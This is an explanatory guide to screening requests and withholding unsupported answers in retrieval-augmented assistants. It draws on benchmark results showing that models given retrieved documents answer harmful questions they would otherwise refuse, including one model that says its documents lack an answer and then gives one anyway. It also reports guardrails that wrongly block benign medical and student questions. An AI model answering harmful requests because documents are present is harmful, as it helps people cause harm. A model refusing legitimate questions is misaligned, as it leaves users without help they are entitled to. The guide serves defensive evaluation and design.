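# Blocking risky requests and withholding unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented assistants

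## How a question passes through an assistant that checks before and after it answers

A retrieval-augmented assistant (RAG assistant) answers questions from a chosen collection of documents. For each question, it finds relevant passages and gives them, along with the question, to a large language model (a program that generates text), which writes an answer from them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) lists the usual reasons for building one: the model invents fewer facts, an organisation can use its own documents and update them without retraining the model, and the answer can point to its sources.

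The model may still comply with a request it should have refused, or write things that the retrieved passages do not support. Many systems therefore check both the request and the draft answer. An input guardrail, separate from the answering model, decides before generation whether a request may proceed. A faithfulness gate comes after generation and releases, repairs or withholds the draft according to how well the passages support it. Both checks make mistakes, and refusing a good question also does harm, such as when a student misses a deadline because the assistant would not give the date.

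### One question from start to finish

*Carolina Guide* describes an assistant that Torkian and Zhou (2026) built at the University of South Carolina to answer student questions, such as whether one course can count towards two requirements. Students otherwise wait 24 to 48 hours for an adviser to reply by email. In their tests, Torkian and Zhou gave the assistant 16 policy documents, split into 264 passages. Five components, which they call agents, handle each question in a fixed order.

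The first agent classifies the question, identifies the department it concerns, and serves as the input guardrail. A student who asks for a course recommendation, a prediction about a petition, or personal data gets a fixed refusal, sometimes with a suggested rephrasing, and the system does not search the documents. The question about double-counting passes this check.

Other systems do the same job with different components. *ECHO* (2026), a health assistant, first uses three pattern-matching rules to screen each message in under a millisecond for attempts to override the system's instructions, explicit signs of crisis, and off-topic requests. If a rule matches, the system never calls the language model. Otherwise, a trained classifier examines the message, because a dangerous medical question may contain no openly harmful wording.

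The Carolina Guide next retrieves passages by comparing lists of numbers that represent the question and each passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It takes up to 20 passages whose similarity to the question is at least 0.15, then keeps ten, using a ranking rule that weighs similarity to the question against repetition.

Before the model writes anything, a system can check whether the retrieved passages provide sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer. The Carolina Guide has only a rough version of this check. If no passage scores at least 0.15, it refuses to answer and refers the student to a human adviser. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a second student-policy assistant, JAMN Bot, which likewise gives a controlled reply when its search returns nothing relevant enough.

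A passage's similarity to a question is weak evidence that it contains enough to answer it, since a passage can be about double-counting and leave out the rule for this student's degree. Torkian and Zhou's results suggest this gap. An experienced adviser graded the top ten passages for each of 90 test questions on a scale from 0 to 3. At least one passage earned a 2 ("relevant") for 98.9% of the questions, but only 13.3% had a passage that earned a 3 ("highly relevant"). Torkian and Zhou attribute this to a scarcity of fully exhaustive answers in the documents. A passage graded 2 may well be enough for many questions, but we can't tell from the grades how many.

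*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models may identify a question as unanswerable, but without enough confidence to act on it. Newer models may do better, but the finding is a reason to have a separate check decide whether to answer.

In the generation step, a third agent drafts an answer with in-text citations. Its prompt instructions and fixed output format discourage forbidden content. The design specifies GPT-4 Turbo for this step, but the tests used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A fourth agent, the Policy Guardrail, then inspects the draft. It corrects minor violations and replaces the draft with a refusal if it finds a major one.

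The Policy Guardrail is narrower than a full faithfulness gate, which compares the draft with the retrieved passages. The guardrail checks whether the draft breaks institutional rules by recommending courses, speculating, including personal data or giving policy from the wrong campus. The system also requires at least one citation in every substantive answer and takes the citation details from its own database, so an answer cannot cite a document that does not exist. The cited document may still not support the sentence before the citation. The fuller gate in *RAGScope* (2026) computes a risk score from the question, the retrieved text and the draft, then sends high-risk drafts to a human reviewer or to a stronger and more expensive verifier.

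The fifth agent delivers the approved answer to the double-counting question with its citations, a confidence score and, where needed, a flag for a human adviser. The full process took 2.8 seconds on average, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

### Three reasons for refusing

The assistant may refuse a request for any of three reasons. The request may be harmful, such as asking how to hurt someone. It may be harmless but out of scope, like "Which courses should I take next term?", which the university has chosen to leave to human advisers. Or it may be allowed, but the documents don't support an answer.

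In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of refusal in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) score the query for whether anyone could answer it from the available information, the model for its confidence in its response, and the query and response for their fit with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1. The system should refuse if any score is 0 and answer if all are 1. For anything in between, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted average or a threshold. This scheme has no obvious place for questions outside an assistant's scope. An institution may decide that its assistant shouldn't answer questions about next term's courses, even though they are neither unanswerable nor unethical.

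The grounds for blocking a request are easy to confuse in test results. Most of the requests that Torkian and Zhou label "unsafe" are out of scope. Of the 14 that count towards their guardrail score, ten ask for course recommendations or speculation, and only three ask for personal data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle a dangerous request. The tests also included no attempts to insert hidden instructions or to overcome the system's safeguards gradually over several turns.

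Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4, a small open model, what method a named work describes for causing fatal car accidents. With no documents, the model refused on the grounds that promoting harmful activities is inappropriate. Given the same question with randomly chosen documents about gardening, it replied that the documents had no information on the subject. Both replies would count as refusals in a simple tally, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal once somebody adds a document that does contain the method.

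Benchmarks differ in which kinds of refusal they count. The scoring instructions in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) define a refusal as a statement that the model cannot answer from the provided context or that its knowledge is limited. Declining a request only because it is dangerous might not meet that definition.

### Faithful answers and true answers

Faithfulness concerns whether the retrieved documents support what the answer says. Truth is a separate matter, and the two come apart in both directions.

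An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. In one of Torkian and Zhou's tests, the system retrieved policy for the Columbia campus in response to a question about the university's Aiken campus, and the Policy Guardrail did not flag the mismatch. An answer that repeated the Columbia rule word for word would have been fully supported by its source but could still have misled a student at Aiken. Answers drawn from an out-of-date handbook can have the same problem.

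An answer can also be true but unsupported. Suppose the retrieved passage explains the fee for dropping a course late, and the model adds the correct deadline from its training data. The student cannot verify that date from the citation, and the model may still give the old date next year, when the deadline has changed. A faithfulness gate should stop or repair this answer even though it is correct.

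A gate that works perfectly guarantees only that an answer is supported. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about checks on procedure, noting that a gate can improve how a system inspects its evidence without guaranteeing factual correctness. It advises builders to keep verifying the answers.

### Two errors, and why they trade

A false refusal occurs when the system refuses, blocks a request or withholds an answer when the user should have received one. A missed refusal occurs when the system answers a question it should have refused. The literature has several names for false refusals, including "over-abstention" in Wen and colleagues' survey and "over-refusal" in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025).

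Torkian and Zhou's guardrail test shows both. They ran 30 queries and excluded one from the count because its refusal came from a failed search rather than a guardrail decision.

| | System answered | System refused |
|---|---|---|
| Should have answered (15) | 14 | 1 false refusal |
| Should have refused (14) | 2 missed refusals | 12 |

Coverage, the share of requests that receive an answer, is 16 out of 29, or 55%. That would be very poor for ordinary traffic, but about half of the test requests deserved a refusal. Selective risk, the share of delivered answers that are wrong or unsupported, cannot be computed because the guardrail results do not include how many of the 16 answers were sound. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 12 correct refusals out of 14 is wide, running from about 60% to 96%.

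Most checks give each request or draft a score and compare it with a threshold. Good and bad cases have overlapping scores, so no threshold separates them perfectly, and letting fewer bad cases through usually means blocking more good ones. A system that refuses everything would miss no bad cases, but it would be useless. Builders look for a tolerable balance between the two errors using a calibration set, a group of labelled examples from the system's own traffic that is set aside for choosing thresholds.

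When the Carolina Guide required no citations, it refused 5.0% of 60 questions, and reviewers found unsupported claims in 2 of the 20 answers they read. Requiring one citation raised refusals to 6.7%, with unsupported claims in 0 of 20 answers. Requiring three raised refusals to 10.0%, with unsupported claims still in 0 of 20. Going from one required citation to three led to two more refusals with no visible benefit, though Torkian and Zhou do not report whether those two questions deserved answers. The drop from 2 answers with unsupported claims to 0 is also well within chance.

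*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a larger experiment with the parts of a RAG system, found that strict checking made the worst answers more faithful but also discarded needed evidence. The pipeline with the strictest checking had a lowest faithfulness score of 0.812 on any question, against 0.714 for the standard pipeline. On questions that need several facts joined together, it discarded 13 or 14 of every 15 retrieved passages. Its judge assessed each passage separately, so it rejected passages that supplied a necessary link but didn't answer the question directly. A judge that assessed the passages together might keep more of the needed evidence without admitting more irrelevant passages, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other.

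### Fail-safe defaults and circuit breakers

Designers also have to decide what happens when no check has settled the matter. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out a classic principle from computer security called "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it permits access. The paper argues for this because a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

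An input guardrail that lists forbidden requests allows anything not on the list, so a gap lets a request through silently. The Carolina Guide's retrieval rule instead withholds an answer by default, unless a passage scores above the threshold. The same choice of default arises when a check breaks or times out. A fail-closed system then gives no answer, while a fail-open system answers without the check.

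The argument only partly applies to assistants. It assumes that people report mistaken refusals, as an employee locked out of a file generally will, but a student may leave without saying anything. Torkian and Zhou report that before their system existed, students gave up searching for policy information within three to five minutes in 43% of sessions. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

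"Circuit breaker" is a related term with three meanings. In software engineering, it is a mechanism that stops a service, or one kind of answer, when failures pass a set limit, and restores it after a successful trial. Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern, which is meant to keep a failing service from disrupting the services that call it. Because the breaker responds to a run of failures, it also blocks harmless requests while it is open.

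Used loosely, the phrase can mean any hard block on a single request, such as the rules in *ECHO* that keep a message from reaching the model. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) uses a similar term, "short-circuit check", for a rule that makes the system abstain immediately if no retrieved document reaches a threshold score. Such a block depends on the request and its documents, not on earlier failures.

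The third meaning comes from model training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train a model to divert the internal patterns of activity that lead to harmful output, so that generation breaks off partway. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, this cut average compliance with harmful requests across ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on a standard test of conversation. Zou and colleagues present the method as an alternative to input and output filters, which they consider cumbersome and often still open to attack. The method changes the answering model itself and does not check whether a university's handbook supports the answer.

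## Test whether the model still refuses harmful requests once documents are added

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but they design most of that training for models working without documents. Answering from retrieved passages is a different task, and a model that reliably refuses without documents may not refuse with them. A builder should therefore test the answering model with the input guardrail and faithfulness gate switched off, to learn how much those checks will have to catch. With the checks on, the builder couldn't tell whether the model or a check had prevented a harmful answer.

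### Adding Wikipedia to eleven models

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model received every question without documents, then again with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question's wording and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe text, judged the responses.

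Adding documents raised the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of 16 categories of harm without documents and all 16 with them. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Harmful paragraphs explain only part of the rise in unsafe answers. An and colleagues found that 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the safe ones. Because the safe sets were far more common, they accounted for 81.8% of its unsafe answers. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

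After reading a sample of these cases, An and colleagues offer two explanations. The model sometimes puts harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about how police track fleeing cars into advice for the driver. It may also add material from its training data, despite being told to use only the documents. Both happened in the police example, where most of the advice came from outside the retrieved text. They suspect that the habit of refusing doesn't carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to test this.

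Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception, because its unsafe answers fell from 3.4% without documents to 2.2% with safe ones. An and colleagues then gave the models 445 harmless questions, along with documents that contained the answers. Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, whereas every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma-7B looked safe partly because it handled documents poorly. A builder who counted only unsafe answers might have chosen it without realizing that it would fail ordinary users.

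*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall in refusals. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful prompts on its own and 85% once it could search Wikipedia. Adding safety instructions to the prompt usually restored some refusals, but in this set-up the refusal rate fell further, to 76%. In tests on a small Llama model, one retrieved document caused most of the drop, and adding more documents or making the search more accurate changed little. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens refusals, but their comparison can't establish that, because even a poor search tends to return something on the subject of the question.

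### Four document conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to separate the presence of documents from what the documents contain. They used 346 questions spread across 20 kinds of harm, each written from a Wikipedia article that contains at least part of the answer. Every model received every question under four conditions:

- no documents;
- random documents, usually three harmless articles on unrelated subjects;
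- on-topic documents, usually three articles on the subject of the question that do not answer it;
- an answer-bearing document, the article from which the question came.

Supplying the articles directly removes the search engine from the test. Otherwise, a poor search might miss the harmful article and make the whole assistant look safer than it is.

In the benchmark, three safety judges vote on whether each reply is harmful, and a separate model checks whether it gives the specific information requested. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave this information for each of the five open models in the study.

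| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Answer-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

The judges rated fewer replies as harmful than these figures might suggest, partly because they passed some replies that presented the information as history or education. On both measures, though, every model did worst when the documents contained the answer. Models behaved most safely overall when given random documents, which counts against the idea that any added text weakens refusals.

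With on-topic documents, the rate of harmful replies from Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly its no-document level or below. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low. Only Qwen's rate clearly increased. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When given on-topic articles, it replied that they did not contain the answer, then gave one anyway.

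### Unwilling or uninformed

Many of the refusals with random documents were for lack of information, like Phi-4's reply about the gardening documents, so the low rates in that condition are less reassuring than they look. The answer-bearing condition is a better test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the documents give it the information it needs to comply.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another language model to sort refusals by their stated reason. It agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the reply opened like a refusal but went on to answer, so a program that only searches for "I'm sorry" would count some harmful answers as refusals.

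Counting only refusals can also overstate how often a model gives harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna, working without tools, gave harmful answers to 2.7% of harmful requests but explicitly refused only 46.0%. Roughly half of its replies were neither explicit refusals nor successful harmful answers, a category that includes some incomplete or wrong replies. A test needs to record harmful answers and refusals separately.

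Whether a reply counts as harmful also depends on the judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. A combined measure, which also included the check on whether replies conveyed the requested information, was 0.56. Some differences were much larger within a single category, such as financial crime, where ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of replies and WildGuard flagged 23.0%.

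The pattern across the four conditions was still broadly the same whichever judge they used. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate, as long as the judge stays the same.

### Why the studies differ on safe documents

An and colleagues found that nine of their eleven models gave more unsafe answers when given safe documents, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in one of five models. Several differences in study design could explain this.

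The choice of questions may matter most. An and colleagues included writing tasks, such as a speech that misleads voters about climate change, and a model can draw on almost any text about the subject when writing one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to generate harmful content and asked for specific information that on-topic articles did not provide. They also excluded specialised advice, while An and colleagues counted some legal, medical and financial advice as unsafe.

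Some of the paragraph sets labelled "safe" may also have contained harmful passages. An and colleagues called a set unsafe only if two models both flagged it, and then corrected false alarms by hand. This procedure is more likely to miss a harmful passage than to flag a harmless one. But if Llama-3-8B responded to the missed sets as it did to the flagged ones, about a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to contain harmful answers to explain all of its 7.9%. That seems too many for labelling errors to be the whole explanation.

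Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, had models fetch a web page and then respond to a harmful request. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.70 with pages on unrelated subjects, and 2.25 with an on-topic page that opposed the harmful act, such as a fact-check or a safety notice.

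Three of these models also appear in the four-condition test, and the results match closely. On-topic pages opposing the harm raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but had no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's weakness appears across different questions, documents and judges, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one benchmark.

Nawal and colleagues also have evidence that the harmful material comes from the model's own knowledge. In a sample of cases where a page had made Qwen-2.5-7B more harmful, about 90% of the three-word sequences in its replies did not appear on the page. For 50 such cases, they estimated the probability that the model would begin with a refusal at 83% without a page and 18% with one. When they replaced the page's harmful-subject terms with neutral placeholders but kept its warnings, the probability rose back to 65%. The subject of the page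 seems to matter more than its stance, at least in this model.

How the text reaches the model has a smaller effect. Averaged over all types of on-topic pages, harmfulness was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request and 2.47 when the same text was already in the prompt.

### What is known about current commercial models

There is little evidence on the models that many organisations would use. An and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small open models, partly because they lacked computing power and partly because their questions would breach commercial providers' terms of service. They also ran each question only once.

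Nawal and colleagues tested six commercial or larger models, all now superseded. On-topic pages that opposed the harm raised average scores by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages exclude copyright requests, which the pages matched poorly.

The nearest results for newer models concern tools rather than documents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models on harmful requests that combine images and text. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of these requests without tools and 18.1% with them, while the average for proprietary models rose from 22.1% to 26.3%. Newer models can evidently still become less safe when their task changes, but these figures don't measure how much retrieved documents would affect them.

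### Running the test on one's own assistant

A builder can test whether a particular assistant still refuses harmful requests once documents are added by running the same harmful questions under all four conditions. The best source of questions is the assistant's own collection. The builder finds documents that a user could misuse and writes questions that those documents answer, then picks other documents on the same topic and checks that they do not contain the answers. The definition of harm has to suit the assistant. As An and colleagues point out, answering a legal question may be acceptable when the collection consists of statutes. For a commercial model, the builder should also get the provider's permission before testing.

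The prompt, the length of the documents and how they reach the model should match the live system. The number of documents should also stay the same across the three conditions that use them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied one answer-bearing article but usually three on-topic ones, so their comparison varied both the content and the number of documents. Placing the harmful document among on-topic ones would avoid this.

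For each condition, the builder records harmful answers, refusals because of harm, refusals for lack of information, and all other replies. At least two automated judges should score the replies, and people should read those on which the judges disagree. Several hundred questions are enough to detect a large increase in the harmful-answer rate but not a small one. With 346 questions and a rate near 10%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points.

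The test should also include harmless questions, with documents that answer them. This helps avoid choosing another model like Gemma-7B and shows whether the model wrongly refuses to answer when the documents are sound.

The results indicate which later check matters most. If harmful answers rise only with documents that contain the answer, the builder can remove those documents or block the requests that call for them. A faithfulness gate would help little, because the retrieved document fully supports a harmful answer copied from it. If harmful answers also rise with documents that are on topic but lack the answer, the model is probably adding material of its own, so cleaning the collection will not be enough. A faithfulness gate is more likely to stop those answers, because the documents do not support them.

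## Screen requests before the model answers

The input guardrail has to block harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. It also has to enforce limits that the model's developer didn't know about, such as a university's decision not to recommend courses. Software can't decide what those limits should be, so the first step is to write a policy.

### Write the policy first

A policy that offers only "block" and "answer" leads to false refusals, because many sensitive requests deserve some kind of reply. The assistant can also answer with limits or pass the request to a person. A university assistant might treat four messages about medicines like this:

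| Message | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Where can I collect my prescription? | Answer normally |
| Can I drink while taking this antibiotic? | Answer with limits: quote the health centre's advice and suggest asking a pharmacist |
| I've taken too many tablets. | Pass to a person: show the emergency number and alert the staff on call |
| How many tablets would poison my roommate without anyone noticing? | Block |

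A rule that blocked the whole subject would turn away three people who needed help.

The policy should give examples of what each rule allows and what it forbids. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a sample policy that forbids recommending medical treatment without stating uncertainty or suggesting a professional, but allows general educational information. Rules like these apply to the reply, which doesn't exist yet when an input guardrail runs. The guardrail can still identify the type of request and attach an instruction for the answering model, such as to quote the health centre's advice and add nothing else.

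*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) turns a policy into rules for an assistant that searches the web and writes long reports. A language model assigns each request a category and a severity from 1 to 3. The system stops if the severity is 3 and rewrites the request if it is 1 or 2. If the model's confidence falls below a threshold, a person decides, and the system raises that threshold when similar past requests were high-risk. This person is sometimes a reviewer and sometimes the user, who can mark the request as safe. Letting users decide makes little sense for harmful requests, since they would be approving their own requests.

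The workplace messaging service Slack lets each customer adjust part of its filtering policy. The default setting aims to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also aims to block attempts to profile employees, for instance by performance, and "None" removes these filters but leaves Slack's other safeguards on. Slack says customers may want to change the setting if it blocks legitimate work, such as asking policy questions or searching for security information.

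### Word and pattern rules

The simplest guardrail cleans up the text of a request, for example by putting it in lower case and removing odd spacing, then checks it against a list of words or patterns. The rules in *ECHO* work this way and add almost no delay.

Patterns work well for text with a fixed form, such as a student number or a well-known phrase for overriding the system's instructions. They miss paraphrases, misspellings and other languages. For example, if an operator responds to a complaint by blocking "What dose of ibuprofen is safe?", the rule won't match "ibuprofen max per day".

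Rules also block harmless requests that contain a listed word. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which computer users use to mean ending a process. A builder can easily estimate how often this happens by running each proposed rule over a month of past requests and reading the matches. Broad rules are safer when a match doesn't block the request. For example, if the word "overdose" brings up an emergency number above the normal answer, a false match barely inconveniences the user.

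### Matching topics with embeddings

The program can use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts in the search, to detect requests on topics the assistant should avoid. To block requests for course recommendations, for example, the builder writes perhaps 30 such requests and stores their embeddings. The program then compares each new request's embedding with the stored ones and blocks the request if its similarity to the closest one is above a threshold. Alternatively, the builder can store examples of permitted requests and have the program block anything that resembles none of them.

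Matching requests to topics by their embeddings catches many paraphrases that a word list would miss. It adds little delay, because the assistant usually needs the request's embedding for its search anyway. But embeddings capture the subject of a request much better than its purpose. "How do I report someone who bought an essay?" and "How do I buy an essay without anyone reporting me?" may get nearly the same score, because they have the same subject and similar wording. A forbidden sentence can also go unnoticed in a long request that is otherwise permitted, because a single embedding represents the whole request. Topic matching is therefore better for keeping an assistant within its scope than for judging whether a request is harmful.

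A language model can check scope more carefully, but it takes longer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) required a decision in under 100 milliseconds. Some smaller models rejected out-of-scope and adversarial requests about as well as larger ones, but blocked far more legitimate requests. The chosen model approved 99–100% of benign requests in three test sets, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds.

### Trained safety classifiers

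A safety classifier learns from labelled examples to tell safe text from unsafe text. Current open classifiers include Meta's Llama Guard 4, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Most are language models. The program inserts the list of forbidden categories and the conversation into a template, and the classifier writes a short verdict, typically "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category.

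The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples. Some come in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. A classifier's main advantage over a word list is that it can tell such requests apart, even in phrasings that nobody thought to list.

A classifier also reflects its developer's policy on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context. The builder treats this label as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The technical report scores both modes by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. The largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test, but 68.8 and 81.3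 on OpenAI's moderation test. Each test suits a different mode because the two define unsafe content differently.

The report's average of 90.0 for this model takes the score from whichever mode did better on each of seven English tests of requests. A builder has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86, level with the older WildGuard (85.8) and slightly below another open classifier, PolyGuard (87.0).

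F1 doesn't show how many ordinary users a classifier would turn away. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measured this with 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 benign clinical questions.

| Guardrail | Harmful queries blocked | Benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

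The three open classifiers caught nearly all the harmful queries but would have refused 38 to 74 of every 1,000 clinicians or patients who asked a legitimate question. OpenAI's service would have refused almost none of these people, but it missed more than half of the harmful queries.

Results like these don't transfer well to other traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,445 prompts, many of which were disguised attacks. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 8.8% of the benign ones, while Granite Guardian 3.3-8B caught 77.1% and wrongly blocked 12.0%. The Llama Guard models wrongly blocked only 1–3% of the benign prompts, but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. On the medical questions, a Llama Guard model had caught almost all the harmful requests and blocked more harmless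 ones than any other model. Differences in model size and version may explain part of this reversal, but a builder still can't assume that a product family is always strict or lenient.

Harmless requests that sound dangerous are especially hard for guardrails to classify. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-8B on two collections of them, XSTest and OR-Bench, using a score that combines the share of harmless requests passed with the share of harmful ones caught. A perfect score is 1. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.916 on XSTest but only 0.341 on OR-Bench, which means at least one of the two OR-Bench shares was about 34% or less. Qwen3Guard catches most harmful requests in other tests, so it was probably blocking most of the harmless ones here. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), by contrast, a version of Llama Guard rejected only 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, and 33 of 1,805 benign prompts overall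 (1.8%).

The delay depends mostly on the classifier's size and how much text it has to write. *GLiGuard* (2026) timed Qwen3Guard-8B at 423 to 486 milliseconds per check, compared with 26 milliseconds for a classifier that has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and assigns labels without writing text. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured much shorter times on a recent NVIDIA chip. A 14-token verdict took 27 milliseconds with a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 39 milliseconds with one of 4 billion. These figures exclude the time to read the request. The researchers are promoting their own chip, but that gives them no reason to make NVIDIA's look faster. A small classifier adds little delay to an assistant that takes a few seconds to answer, such as the Carolina Guide.

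### A general model with the policy as text

None of these classifiers has learned this university's rule against predicting the outcome of petitions. A general language model can apply such a rule if the builder writes it into the prompt. The model reads the policy and the request, identifies which rule applies, and returns a verdict that the program can act on. The builder can change the policy by editing the prompt. The first agent in the Carolina Guide works roughly this way.

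OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model built for this purpose. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that it comes with no default policy, so a builder has to supply one. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared the 20-billion-parameter version, using their own policy, with the much smaller Qwen3Guard-4B. On seven English tests of requests, gpt-oss-safeguard tied on two and scored lower on five. It might have scored higher with a policy written to match each test's labels. It should be most useful for applying rules that no general classifier covers, which these tests don't measure.

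Reasoning about a policy takes time. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its reasoning model should assess, and sometimes runs the reasoning model alongside the answer instead of before it. Running it alongside the answer reduces the delay, but the user may read a bad answer before the verdict arrives.

Screening that makes several model calls in sequence can cause an intolerable delay. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a language model that reads computer security logs, some of which contained hidden attacks on the model. The model alone recognised 25.0% of 200 attacks. With NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding screening checks, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds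 because each accepted line needed three model calls in sequence. An analyst might accept that wait for an incident report, but it is too long for a student checking a deadline.

The choice of model matters too. Huang and colleagues tried three in their guardrails. With GPT-5, the whole system successfully defended against 62.5% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 5.9% of harmless ones. It defended against about 54% with either GPT-4o or o4-mini, but wrongly refused 3.7% with GPT-4o and 6.5% with o4-mini. Choosing o4-mini over GPT-4o would therefore have led to more wrong refusals without making the system safer. All three models have since been superseded, so a builder would need to repeat the comparison with current ones.

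### Why most blocks may be mistakes

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones, close to the rate in *HE-Guardrail*. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and blocks 1,980 harmless ones. Only about a third of its 2,930 blocks are correct.

The guardrail is accurate on both harmful and harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces many false refusals. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the same guardrail would make 95 correct blocks and 1,998 false refusals, so fewer than one block in twenty would be correct. A university assistant may well receive a similarly low share of harmful requests.

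Catching more harmful requests barely changes the proportion of blocks that are wrong. In the original example, even if the guardrail caught all 1,000 harmful requests, two-thirds of its blocks would still be wrong. If it kept its 95% catch rate but blocked 1% of harmless requests instead of 2%, about half of its blocks would be right.

At the rates in the medical results, Llama Guard 3-1B would miss 14 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 7,326 harmless ones out of the same 100,000 requests, while OpenAI's moderation service would miss 540 and wrongly refuse 198. Choosing between them depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one, and so does setting thresholds.

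### Send doubtful requests to a second check

A second check on blocked requests can remove many false refusals. In the example, the first guardrail would send its 2,930 flagged requests to a slower, more careful model. If that model cleared 90% of the harmless requests and confirmed 95% of the harmful ones, false refusals would fall from 1,980 to 198, and misses would rise from 50 to about 98. More than four in five of the remaining blocks would be correct, and 97% of users would not have to wait for the second model. The calculation assumes that the second model does equally well on requests the first one misclassified, but similar classifiers may make the same mistakes.

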